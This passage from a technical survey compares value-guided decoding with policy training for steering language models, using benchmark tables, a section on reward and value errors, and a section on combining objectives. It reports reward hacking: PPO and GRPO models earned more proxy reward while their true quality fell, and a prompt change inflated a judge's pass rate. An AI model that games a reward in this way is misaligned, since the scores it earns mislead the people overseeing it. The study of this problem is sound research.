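In a chat test with Llama 2 7B, value augmented sampling beat DPO in 55% of comparisons and roughly tied with best-of-128. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations on subjects outside the training data, the same models scored 3.38 (unsteered), 3.91 (DPO) and 4.29 (value augmented sampling).

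### How fair the preference tests are

PPO in the chat test is the weakest baseline. Han and colleagues tried three implementations and more than 20 combinations of settings, but training remained unstable, and they report their best run. This is evidence that PPO can be hard to use, but it doesn't show how a successful PPO run would compare. On summaries, where PPO did train properly, they tried three KL penalties. They tried DPO with three learning rates but only one β, and it learned from fixed pairs. They also tried three learning rates for value augmented sampling, but its β can be changed after training with almost no extra computation, so they could try many values and use the one with the highest reward.

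The difference in compute favours guidance more clearly. The value model in these tests was as large as the base model, so scoring 20 candidates per token takes about 21 times the compute of running a trained policy. The column for PPO with tree search gives both methods the same compute, and there value augmented sampling's average win rate falls from 60.1% to 57.0%. Extra compute therefore appears to explain about a third of its lead over PPO. However, value augmented sampling achieved similar quality to best-of-128 with about a sixth of the compute.

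Guidance outperformed the trained policies in Mudgal and colleagues' comparison, even though their measure of drift favours the trained policies in two ways. The upper bound described earlier overstates how far blockwise selection drifts. They also measure divergence over whole responses, a quantity that PPO and DPO optimise directly and token-level guidance does not.

A method can earn high reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so rewards alone would be a poor way to pick a winner. On conciseness, PPO earned more reward than value augmented sampling, yet GPT-4 preferred the latter's summaries. Both papers therefore add a separate judge. PaLM 2-L, the judge used by Mudgal and colleagues, is less independent than GPT-4 because it belongs to the same family as their policy and reward model. Length may also have influenced its judgments. Guidance for helpfulness made replies longer,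 and the win rate fell when they added a penalty to keep the length unchanged.

### Value guidance in mathematics

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often a single sampled solution was correct. Its Q♯ results use a value model with one billion parameters.

| Test | Base model | Unsteered | Guided by expected reward | Guided by Q♯ |
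|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| MATH | Llama 3 70B | 45.6% | – | 46.4% |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.6% | – | 63.1% |

A small value model can help a model 70 times its size because judging a partial solution is often easier than writing one. At this scale, scoring 20 candidates per token adds only about 29% to the compute. A value model with three billion parameters raised the last two figures to 46.7% and 64.1%. The gains on MATH are small for a test of 500 problems, where each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, but Q♯ improved on the unsteered model in all six rows.

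Voting improved accuracy more than guidance did. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, taking the most common answer from eight unguided solutions raised accuracy from 43.9% to 57.0%, a gain of 13 points, while guiding a single solution added about 3 points. By the earlier compute formula, eight unguided solutions take a little over twice the compute of one guided solution. Combining the two methods by voting over eight guided solutions raised accuracy to 60.1%.

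None of these mathematics tests includes PPO or GRPO, so they can't show whether value guidance is better than policy training. Yuan and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model by 18 points, but they used a different base model and different benchmarks.

### The star-graph task

Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with policy training on an artificial planning problem, finding a route through a star graph, which has a central node with several paths leading out of it. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, a start node at the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the route. Only the first step is difficult, because each node after that has just one way forward.

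Ordinary next-token training teaches the model to pick one of the paths at random and follow it to the end, which succeeds 20% of the time when there are five paths. The experiment tested whether further training or guidance could remove this shortcut, and measured accuracy on new graphs.

| Method | Type | Accuracy with d paths |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Policy training | 1/d or lower |
| RPO, a variant of DPO | Policy training | 1/d or lower |
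| DPO | Policy training | 0 |
| Controlled decoding | Value guidance | Nearly perfect |
| Q♯ | Value guidance | Nearly perfect |

DPO failed completely because it lowered the probability of both the correct and the incorrect paths. The other failures are more surprising, because a model that guesses among five paths often finds the right one, which gave REINFORCE plenty of successes to learn from. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is hard for a transformer to unlearn. A separate value model avoids this problem because it only has to judge whether a chosen first node leads to the goal.

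The experiment shows that value guidance can correct a fault that remains after policy training. It doesn't show how common such faults are, because the task was designed to produce one. It also gives no reason to prefer the soft value over the expected reward, since both worked.

### Power sampling

Some researchers suspect that policy training on mathematics mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it already considered probable. If so, a suitable sampling method might achieve the same result without training, a reward or a value model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing responses from the power distribution:

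π_power(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^α

With α = 4, the setting they use, a response that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable. Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but one token at a time, without accounting for the tokens that follow. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate the difference with a model that answers "what is 2 + 2?" either by planning a calculation or by guessing.

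| Response | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, correct answer | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, wrong answer | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess, correct answer | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, wrong answer | 27% | 26% | 14% |

The base model starts with a guess 60% of the time, so a low temperature makes guessing even more common. The power distribution favours planning, because a plan followed by the correct answer is the most probable complete response. The base model answers correctly 71% of the time, compared with 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution.

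*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that the power distribution is the tilted distribution from the earlier sections with the reward β(α − 1) log π_ref(y|x). Power sampling uses the base model's own confidence instead of an outside reward, so it can help only where the model's most probable responses also tend to be correct.

Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The sampler writes 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version with probability

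min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])

where p is the base model's probability for the text and q is the probability of producing it by this kind of rewriting. After ten attempts, the sampler adds the next 192 tokens. For an average MATH500 solution, this takes about nine times as many generated tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared the method with models trained by GRPO on the MATH training set. MATH500 tests similar problems, while HumanEval tests programming.

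| Test | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
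| HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Karan and Du conclude that power sampling is on par with GRPO in mathematics and can beat it elsewhere. The Qwen results support a weaker version of this claim. GRPO led by about 3.5 points on MATH500, and power sampling led by 4 to 6 points on programming, which the GRPO models were not trained on. The Phi results are weak evidence about GRPO in general, because that training run barely improved mathematics and made programming worse. Much of power sampling's improvement came from lowering the temperature, which adds no computation and accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

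### What later tests found

Faster samplers soon removed most of the delay. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) applied sequential Monte Carlo to the power distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, this method was about as accurate as the original sampler (71.5% versus 70.6%) and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for the original.

Their programming results show how much a test's set-up can matter. Ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.0% of HumanEval problems, almost twice the 32.9% that Karan and Du report for the same model. From this higher starting point, the original power sampler added 12 percentage points instead of 29.

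Simple voting performs well in mathematics. Ji and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem and took the most common answer. This scored 78.9%, compared with 75.8% for their faster power sampler and 78.5% for a single solution from the GRPO model. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than open-ended writing. Their sampler also raised the MATH500 score by one point for a DeepSeek model already trained with GRPO.

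Talwar and colleagues questioned whether the samplers reach the power distribution. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 drafts, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final drafts had only six distinct openings. They then tried a much simpler rule, which keeps the four most probable of 16 drafts every 64 tokens and copies them. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. The gains therefore seem to come from selecting probable text, whether or not the sampler reaches the power distribution.

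They also trained models to match the power distribution more closely. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 rose to 78.4%, compared with 76.9% for Power-SMC. For Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was lower than with Power-SMC. Training the Qwen base model failed because its responses became extremely short. Every additional token lowers the probability of a response, so the power distribution gives more weight to short responses, and a sampler that only approximates it may work better.

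In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran a harder test, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They trained their own GRPO models from Qwen3 base models. The table averages their results on the 2024 and 2025 contests. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

| Base model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
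|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 26.5% |

Power sampling gave no gain over greedy decoding, which needs only one pass through the response, and it scored far below the trained models. The greedy figures come from a single run on 60 problems, so they don't prove that power sampling is worse than greedy decoding. On the easier MATH-500 problems, power sampling achieved 18–27% of the gain from GRPO across three base models.

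Length may explain part of the failure. AIME solutions can run to thousands of tokens, and the sampler explores long texts less effectively. With power sampling, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. All methods had the same limit of 8,192 tokens per response, but power sampling used far more compute to produce each one.

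### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues built a diagnostic decoder called RL-REPLACE to test how much of the trained model's behaviour is needed when sampling from the base model isn't enough. It runs the base model and the GRPO model on the same prefix. If both models rank the same token first, the decoder samples from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the GRPO model's first choice.

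On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the four-billion-parameter base model solved 10.0%, the GRPO model 19.3% and the RL-REPLACE decoder 18.4%. RL-REPLACE recovered 90.5% of the GRPO model's gain over the base model (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%) while taking about 4% of its tokens from the GRPO model. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

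These results show that the useful change in behaviour is concentrated at a small share of positions, but they don't measure how many of the model's weights changed. The borrowed tokens are 4% of an average response, which is still about 250 tokens, and each one becomes part of the prefix and affects what the base model writes next. Responses from RL-REPLACE averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the GRPO model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

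The GRPO model usually starts with "Alright". Making the base model start with that token too, with no other replacements, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the later changes without the trained model. At each point of disagreement, they used the base model's first choice instead of the GRPO model's. Combined with the "Alright" opening, this reached only 14.7% accuracy. They also wrote rules that inserted "Wait", a word the GRPO model often uses before checking its work. One rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

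The replacements suggest why simple rules fail. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model never solved in 16 attempts, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were words such as "Alright" and "Wait". The right token depends on the problem and the text so far, and the GRPO model learned to choose it through policy training.

RL-REPLACE needs a fully trained model, so it isn't an alternative to policy training. It also runs both models at every step to find where they disagree. In the terms used earlier, it is guided decoding with a trained policy as the separate component. A value model that could recognise the same 4% of choices might achieve a similar gain, but the experiment didn't test one.

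Using the base model for most tokens did have one advantage over using the trained model alone. Zhang and colleagues counted how many problems each method solved at least once in 256 attempts. RL-REPLACE solved 67.5%, the GRPO model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Only RL-REPLACE's lead over the GRPO model is statistically significant. Policy training had made the GRPO model's responses more alike, so further attempts found fewer new solutions. RL-REPLACE kept more of the base model's variety, but each attempt required running two models.

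## What happens when the reward or value estimates are wrong?

Steering can go wrong because of reward errors or value errors. A reward error is a mismatch between the reward and what people want, as when a reward model scores long answers too highly. A value error is a mismatch between a value model's prediction and the finished text's actual reward. Reward errors affect both guided decoding and policy training, because both aim at the same tilted distribution for a given reward. Value errors mainly affect guided decoding, although errors in a critic can cause similar problems in policy training.

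### Best-of-N with a flawed reward model

Best-of-N shows the effect of reward errors most simply because it involves no value model or training. Suppose a base model answers a mathematics question correctly 10% of the time, and once in 1,000 responses it writes a wrong answer that looks like a textbook proof. The reward model gives these textbook-style wrong answers a score of 2, correct answers 1, and all other wrong answers 0. With these invented numbers, best-of-N gives the following results.

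| N | Returns a correct answer | Returns an overrated answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 95% | 5% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 1.63 |

Even if the reward model scores 99.9% of the base model's responses correctly, a large sample is likely to contain an overrated answer, which best-of-N then returns. As the sample grows, the average score keeps rising while true quality falls, a pattern known as over-optimisation or reward hacking.

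The tilted distribution has the same weakness. At β = 0.3, close to the best setting for this example, 62% of its responses are correct and 18% are overrated. At β = 0.1, more than 99% are overrated. Perfect policy training and perfect guided decoding would both produce these results.

Some reward errors are harmless. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant to every score doesn't affect best-of-N, just as it doesn't affect the tilted distribution.

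Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a better policy in true reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound is

C/N + √(N × ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. C is the coverage coefficient, which is high if the base model rarely writes the better policy's responses:

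C = average of π_better(response) / π_ref(response) over responses drawn from π_better

In the example, a policy that keeps only the base model's correct answers has a C of 10. Increasing N reduces C/N because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, but it also increases √(N × ε²) because the sample is more likely to contain an overrated one.

No method that only samples and scores responses can avoid this problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is at least ¼√(C × ε²) when C is 16 or more. If C is 25 and the typical reward error ε is 0.1, the worst-case loss is at least 0.125, however much computation the method uses. Best-of-N generally does worse than this limit, because even with the ideal N, its guaranteed loss shrinks only with the cube root of C × ε², not the square root.

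Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which charges more for large increases in a response's probability. The new target is

π(response) = π_ref(response) × max(0, (score − t) / γ)

where γ is the weight of the penalty and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now rises in proportion to its score above the threshold, instead of exponentially.

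The method draws N responses to estimate t, then considers responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, γ = 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.51. The method then rejects ordinary wrong answers, accepts a correct answer about one time in three and always accepts an overrated one. Correct answers are 100 times as common as overrated ones, so they make up 97% of the output. A larger N brings the output closer to this target without changing the target, so increasing N can't push quality below a guaranteed level.

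Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and up to 8,192 responses per problem. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
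| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model, with which best-of-N did worse than no steering. The other differences are small compared with the margins of error, which are about one point on each figure. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best γ for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N. Their theory predicts little difference between the two methods on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, if N is well chosen.

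### The limits of steering with a proxy reward

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain in reward from perfect steering:

gain = β × [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

In the earlier example, tilting at β = 0.25 raised accuracy from 10% to 86%. The two divergences there are 1.58 and 1.45, and β times their sum is 0.76, which matches the gain in accuracy.

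They also express the gain as a covariance, which covers the case where steering uses a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for the true one:

gain in true reward = covariance of (true reward, exp(proxy reward/β) / Z)

Z is the average of exp(proxy reward/β) over the base model's responses, and the covariance is taken over the same responses. The covariance is negative if steering gives extra weight mainly to bad responses. In the example with proof-like answers, the gain is +0.52 at β = 0.3 and −0.10 at β = 0.1.

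A reward error multiplies a response's weight by exp(error/β). If the reward model overrates a response by 0.2, the factor is 1.2 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore describe the loss from using a proxy reward as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β. Strictly, that growth rate applies to the weights. If the true reward has a fixed range, the loss levels off once bad responses dominate.

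Averaging several reward models can reduce the loss. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. If every model overrated proof-like answers, so would their average. Developers often build these models from the same base model, which makes shared errors more likely.

In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-N achieved close to the highest reward theoretically possible at each KL divergence, while the best runs of PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it. At the highest divergences, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt. These tests measured the reward model's own score, so they show which method optimises a given reward most efficiently, but not which works best when the reward is wrong.

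### How trained policies exploit a reward

On conciseness, PPO earned more reward but produced worse summaries. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and describe it as a common problem when training optimises the policy directly.

The result is suggestive, but it concerns only one of three rewards. On the other two, PPO earned less reward as well. Value errors may also have accidentally protected the guided model, since a decoder can't fully exploit a flaw in the reward that its value model doesn't predict. Guidance can still exploit a reward, as the longer replies in Mudgal and colleagues' helpfulness test suggest.

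*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more severe case, in which GRPO training lowered a legal reasoning model's accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 held-out examples. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The responses also became longer and used more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

The decline began early, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and accuracy on 84 examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a low value did not rule out reward hacking. If that figure is an average per token, as is common in GRPO training, the divergence over a whole response was much larger.

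Wahi explains why drift alone can't predict the damage. A small change can do harm if it favours a bad response that the base model already writes fairly often, while a large change can be harmless if the reward is accurate for the new responses. The method also matters, because best-of-N can return only one of its N samples, whereas weight updates can make a behaviour that was extremely rare become common on every prompt.

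### Why value errors build up over a response

Even with a perfect reward, small value errors can add up over a long response. In the earlier example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response passes if it contains no *c*. Overestimating the value by 10% after every *a* raises that letter's share from 50% to 52.4%.

The expected number of extra *a*'s grows in proportion to the length of the response, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. The shift is therefore about half a standard deviation after 100 letters, 1.5 after 1,000 and 4.8 after 10,000. Every response still passes, so an accuracy test would miss the problem. If the overrated token led to worse text, quality would suffer too.

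The errors add up because the estimates don't agree with one another. Consistent estimates of the chance of passing would satisfy the Bellman equation described earlier. The decoder's probability for a whole response is a product over its tokens. If V is consistent, the intermediate values cancel, leaving

π(response) = π_ref(response) × V(response) / V(prompt)

Only two estimates remain, so if each is within 10% of the truth, a response's probability is off by at most a factor of 1.21, whatever its length. In the inconsistent example, by contrast, a string of 1,000 *a*'s is about 10^20 times too probable.

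In another example, a value model's estimates reflect each token one step late. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. At the β that Rohatgi and colleagues choose, the tilted distribution has 73% 1s. A late estimate gives both candidates for the next digit the same value, so guidance has no effect and the output stays at 50% 1s. The estimate does show whether the previous digit was good, but an ordinary decoder can't go back and change it.

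### Correcting mistakes by backtracking

VGB, the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, allows the decoder to delete its last token. At each step, the decoder chooses at random among these moves:

- adding a token, with weight π_ref(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)
- deleting the last token, with weight V(prefix)

For a graded reward, exp(soft value/β) replaces V. In the three-letter example, the decoder deletes a letter 51.2% of the time after an *a* and 48.8% after a *b*. The overestimate makes the decoder choose *a* too often, but it also makes the decoder delete *a* more often, and the two effects cancel in the long run.

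Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB can come as close as desired to the target distribution if the value estimates are within a constant factor of the truth and the decoder has access to the exact reward of each finished response. Without exact final rewards, VGB can't fully remove the errors, but it still prevents them from compounding as the response gets longer. A low mean squared error is not enough for such guarantees, because a value model can be accurate on average and still be uninformative where accuracy matters.

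A backtracking decoder moves back almost as often as forward, so the number of moves grows roughly with the square of the response length. A 1,000-token response takes on the order of a million moves, compared with 1,000 for ordinary guidance.

Rohatgi and colleagues ran their main language-model experiment on a small transformer trained on strings of matching brackets. They gave it an unusual opening that it rarely completed correctly, trained a value model on its attempts, and drew 3,000 completions with each method.

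| Method | Accuracy | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB corrected most of the mistakes of ordinary guidance but took 23 times as many steps. Choosing the best of eight candidates took less computation than VGB and was slightly more accurate, but it produced few distinct answers. VGB is therefore most useful when variety matters. The momentum version of VGB changes direction less often, which saves most of the extra steps. But in another test, the momentum version matched the target distribution no better than ordinary guidance, while standard VGB did better on all 12 openings tested.

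Results on ordinary text were more modest. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reproduced the correct spread of lengths better than ordinary guidance did and performed about equally well on two other measures. It also wrote more coherent sentences when the task was to avoid the letter "e". These responses had at most 32 tokens, so the experiments don't show whether backtracking is practical for longer ones.

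### Critic errors in policy training

A critic can make the same mistakes as a value model. Han and colleagues suggest that critic errors make PPO's updates noisy and lead it to worse policies, but they did not test this explanation separately. The later experiments with tracking-value PPO make the explanation plausible, because an ordinary critic predicted changes in the probability of success no better than random guessing.

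Random critic errors partly cancel over many updates, but systematic ones may not. Suppose a critic overrates every prefix that ends in a particular phrase. If PPO relies heavily on the critic's later estimates, it gives that phrase a positive advantage and makes the policy more likely to produce it. The phrase can remain common after developers discard the critic, because the error has changed the policy's weights.

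Policy training can correct such errors. The policy keeps writing complete responses and receiving their actual rewards, so the critic can learn that the phrase leads to poor results. A fixed value model repeats its error in every response until a developer retrains it. GRPO avoids critic errors, but the legal example shows that it is still vulnerable to reward errors.

A trained policy can also accumulate errors over a response. If it gives *a* a probability of 52.4% at every step, it produces the same excess as the guided decoder. The policy's log ratio to the base model is still a consistent value function, but for the wrong reward. Training can reduce this error by comparing the probability of a whole response with its reward, as TBRM does. Ordinary token-by-token guidance doesn't include this comparison.

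### Detecting and reversing the errors

The reward can rise even when it is wrong, so both approaches need a second measure of quality to detect errors. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23% to 80%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

A developer can check for reward errors before any policy training by scoring base-model responses with both the reward model and a more trusted measure. The covariance formula then gives an estimate of the true gain at several values of β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough for this estimate, though small values of β needed more. The check can miss rare flaws. If the base model writes an answer that the reward model overrates once in 1,000 responses,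 a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

A model's internal activations may also help detect over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies. The policy's activations differed clearly between eight over-optimised responses and eight normal ones, but the sample is too small to show how reliable a detector would be.

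Value errors are easier to detect because the reward determines the correct value. A developer can compare the predictions with the rewards of completions from the base model, as Han and colleagues did. Sometimes the value model's own scores are enough. In the bracket experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues found that average value estimates fell soon after a mistake, well before the end of the response.

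Guidance is also easier to reverse. A developer can immediately raise β, reduce N or turn the value model off, because the base model's weights have not changed. Correcting the value model takes more work, but if its training data came from the base model, the developer can rescore those responses instead of generating new ones.

Correcting the reward model after policy training does not change the policy until the developer retrains the policy or returns to an earlier checkpoint. During further training, the policy may also learn to exploit new flaws in the corrected reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

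## Can steering components be combined, adjusted and removed?

A steering component is modular if a developer can change its strength, combine it with a component for another objective, replace it or remove it without retraining anything else. Value models allow most of these operations directly. A trained policy is less obviously modular, because the effects of the reward and β are mixed into the same weights as the model's knowledge of language. But a developer who keeps the base model can use the difference between it and the trained model as a component.

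### Changing the strength

An estimate of expected reward under the base model doesn't depend on β, so a developer can choose a different β for each user or request. Han and colleagues tested this with value models for formality and brevity. As they lowered β, the average word count fell steadily, and explanations of data compression changed from jokes to technical prose. The Q♯ network of Zhou and colleagues also works at any β, as described earlier.

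Policy training fixes β in advance, so trying six values normally takes six training runs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to try them all with one trained model. In the formula for the tilted distribution, dividing β by w raises exp(r/β) to the power w. The ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's already equals exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Therefore

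π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_trained(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^w

where w is the training β divided by the new β. Applying this rule to one token at a time means mixing the two models' logits:

new logits = w × trained logits + (1 − w) × base logits

Setting w to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 imitates training with half the β.

The rule is exact for whole responses but only approximate when applied token by token, because the trained model's token probabilities reflect soft values at the old β. The error can be large. In the earlier tree example, a policy trained perfectly at β = 1 has almost no preference between the branches. Setting w to 10 to imitate β = 0.1 makes it choose the left branch 54% of the time, while the exact policy for β = 0.1 chooses it 0.2% of the time.

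The approximation worked much better in practice. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1 and used mixing to imitate β values from 0.2 down to 0.01. On 1,000 Reddit posts, the win rates from mixing were close to those of models retrained at each β, and both sets of results showed that the original β was too high. Very strong mixing can still damage the text. In a task that required rewriting arguments in natural prose, setting w = 2 reduced invented claims, but at w = 5 the model copied the arguments verbatim and inserted stray characters.

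Mixing roughly doubles generation time and memory because both models must run. A developer can avoid this by using mixing to find a good β and retraining once at that value. *Decoding-time Realignment* and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) both describe this option. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the mixed probabilities.

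### Adding a second objective

Suppose a developer has one value model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness and wants to maximise the sum of the two rewards. For expected rewards, adding the two values is exact, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

V_(a·r₁ + b·r₂) = a × V_(r₁) + b × V_(r₂)

Here a and b are the weights of the two rewards. The value models can come from separate training runs, as long as both estimate values under the same policy.

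Soft values don't add in this way. The soft value of the sum is

β log average of [exp(r₁/β) × exp(r₂/β)]

and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated. When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the error from adding separate soft values is roughly the covariance of the rewards divided by β.

The table shows three prefixes at β = 0.25. For each prefix, a completion passes each of two tests, helpfulness and harmlessness, half the time. Each pass gives a reward of 1.

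| Completions from the prefix | Sum of expected rewards | Sum of soft values | Soft value of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests or neither | 1.00 | 1.66 | 1.83 |
| Pass each test independently | 1.00 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Pass exactly one test | 1.00 | 1.66 | 1.00 |

Adding soft values makes the weight of the last prefix, where the two aims conflict, about 14 times too high. Adding expected rewards gives the correct expected total, but that total is the same for all three prefixes, even though only the first two can lead to a response that passes both tests. Learning a separate distribution for each reward with the method of Zhou and colleagues would not help either, because each distribution is also the same for all three prefixes. A network would have to learn how the two rewards vary together. Finished responses don't have this problem, because a decoder can add their rewards directly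 before using best-of-N.

Adding expected values has worked well in tests. Han and colleagues combined three value models, for attribution, main ideas and conciseness, with equal weights. The combination raised all three rewards and did better than PPO trained on the sum of those rewards. The PPO policy switched between objectives during training, and although it reached a reasonable balance partway through, it ended with a very low score on one of the three.

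Mudgal and colleagues used the same flexibility to add the length penalty described earlier to their helpfulness score during generation. A policy trained with PPO or DPO would have needed retraining for each new weighting.

### Setting the price of harm

Someone still has to choose the weights. If one reward measures helpfulness and another measures harm, a weight chosen by hand gives no direct indication of how much harm will remain. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) starts from a budget for the average harm score, or cost, and calculates the weight that meets it. The decoder then uses the score

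reward − μ × cost

where μ is the price of harm. To find μ, LARA samples several base-model responses to each of a small set of prompts, scores their reward and cost, and minimises

β × average over prompts of log [average of exp((reward − μ × cost)/β)] + μ × budget

The slope of this function is the budget minus the average cost under the tilted distribution. Increasing the penalty weight never raises that average cost, so a binary search can find the smallest weight that meets the budget. The weight is zero if the budget is met without a penalty.

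For example, suppose a base model gives a harmful but useful answer 30% of the time, gives a safe and useful answer 20% of the time, and refuses the other 50% of the time. The helpfulness rewards for these three responses are 1, 0.8 and 0. The cost is 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the others, the budget is 0.1, and β is 0.25.

| Price of harm | Harmful answer | Safe answer | Refusal | Average helpfulness |
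|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 0.93 |
| 0.83 | 10% | 82% | 8% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 0.73 |

A penalty weight of 0.83 just meets the limit on average harm across all responses. Because the limit applies to the average, it permits some severe failures if the other responses are harmless enough. The calculation assumes that users' prompts resemble the calibration prompts and that the decoder samples from the tilted distribution over whole responses. For token-level guidance, the calculated weight is only a heuristic.

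In tests on two three-billion-parameter models, best-of-N stayed within the harm limit with the calculated penalty but exceeded it with lower penalties. On the Llama model, a separate pair of scoring models rated best-of-N's replies as more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a method that trains the weights, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the weights under the same kind of harm limit, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Token-level guidance reduced harm but made replies less helpful than the unsteered model's.

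GPT-4o mini, used as a second judge, rated the best-of-N replies similarly at every trade-off weight. The paper attributes this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Another possible explanation is that changing the weight affected the scoring models' ratings more than the quality of the replies.

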